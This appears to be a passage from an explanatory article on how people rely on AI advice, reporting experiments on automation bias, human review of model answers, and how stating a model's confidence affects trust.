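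Payment made people request advice less often and roughly doubled their accuracy when the AI appeared automatically, but they still answered too often. With payment in experiment 4, people who saw AI advice were right 14% of the time and wrong about 79% of the time, losing about 6.5 cents per question. People without AI lost less than 1 cent per question, but both groups would have done better by always saying "I don't know".

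A human check that starts from the model's answer may therefore add much less protection than the person's usual accuracy suggests. A designer using the deferral rule should measure people's accuracy in the conditions in which they will work. If they will see the model's answer, e should come from tests in which they see it. Another option is to have people record their own answer, or "I don't know", before they see the model's. In the Aberdeen screening study, readers similarly reached their decision before seeing the AI's.

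The experiments can't show whether ordinary AI advice does more harm than good. The advice they used was almost always wrong, so following it almost always hurt. If advice is right 95% of the time, a person who replaces "I don't know" with the AI's answer will usually benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues say no one has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as often when the advice is usually correct. The participants were online volunteers answering film questions for small sums, so trained professionals with more at stake may behave differently.

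The trade-off is clearer in an experiment that included both correct and incorrect advice. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that 359 people answered questions with optional help from a chatbot. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice.

Suppose people checked 1,000 answers from a model that was right 90% of the time, and followed its advice at these rates. They would reject about 20 of the 100 wrong answers, but also about 66 of the 900 correct ones. Even if they corrected every wrong answer they rejected, accuracy would fall from 90% to about 85%. The rates might differ for experts, or for a model that was usually right, but a human check isn't certain to improve accuracy.

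### How people respond to stated uncertainty

A general warning that a system makes mistakes may not stop people from relying on it. In experiments at UC Merced, people controlling a simulated armed drone received advice from a machine. The advice was random, and the researchers told participants it could be wrong, but it still swayed their decisions.

Expressing uncertainty about a particular answer is more informative than giving a general warning. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which 301 people tended to overestimate the accuracy of language models' default explanations, which gave no indication of confidence. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's internal confidence, people judged the answers more accurately.

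Wording that reflects a model's confidence helps only as far as that confidence tracks correctness. If a model is confident that Tuchel still coaches Paris Saint-Germain, such wording will make the outdated answer more persuasive. Showing the date of the information as well would give the reader a reason to check it.
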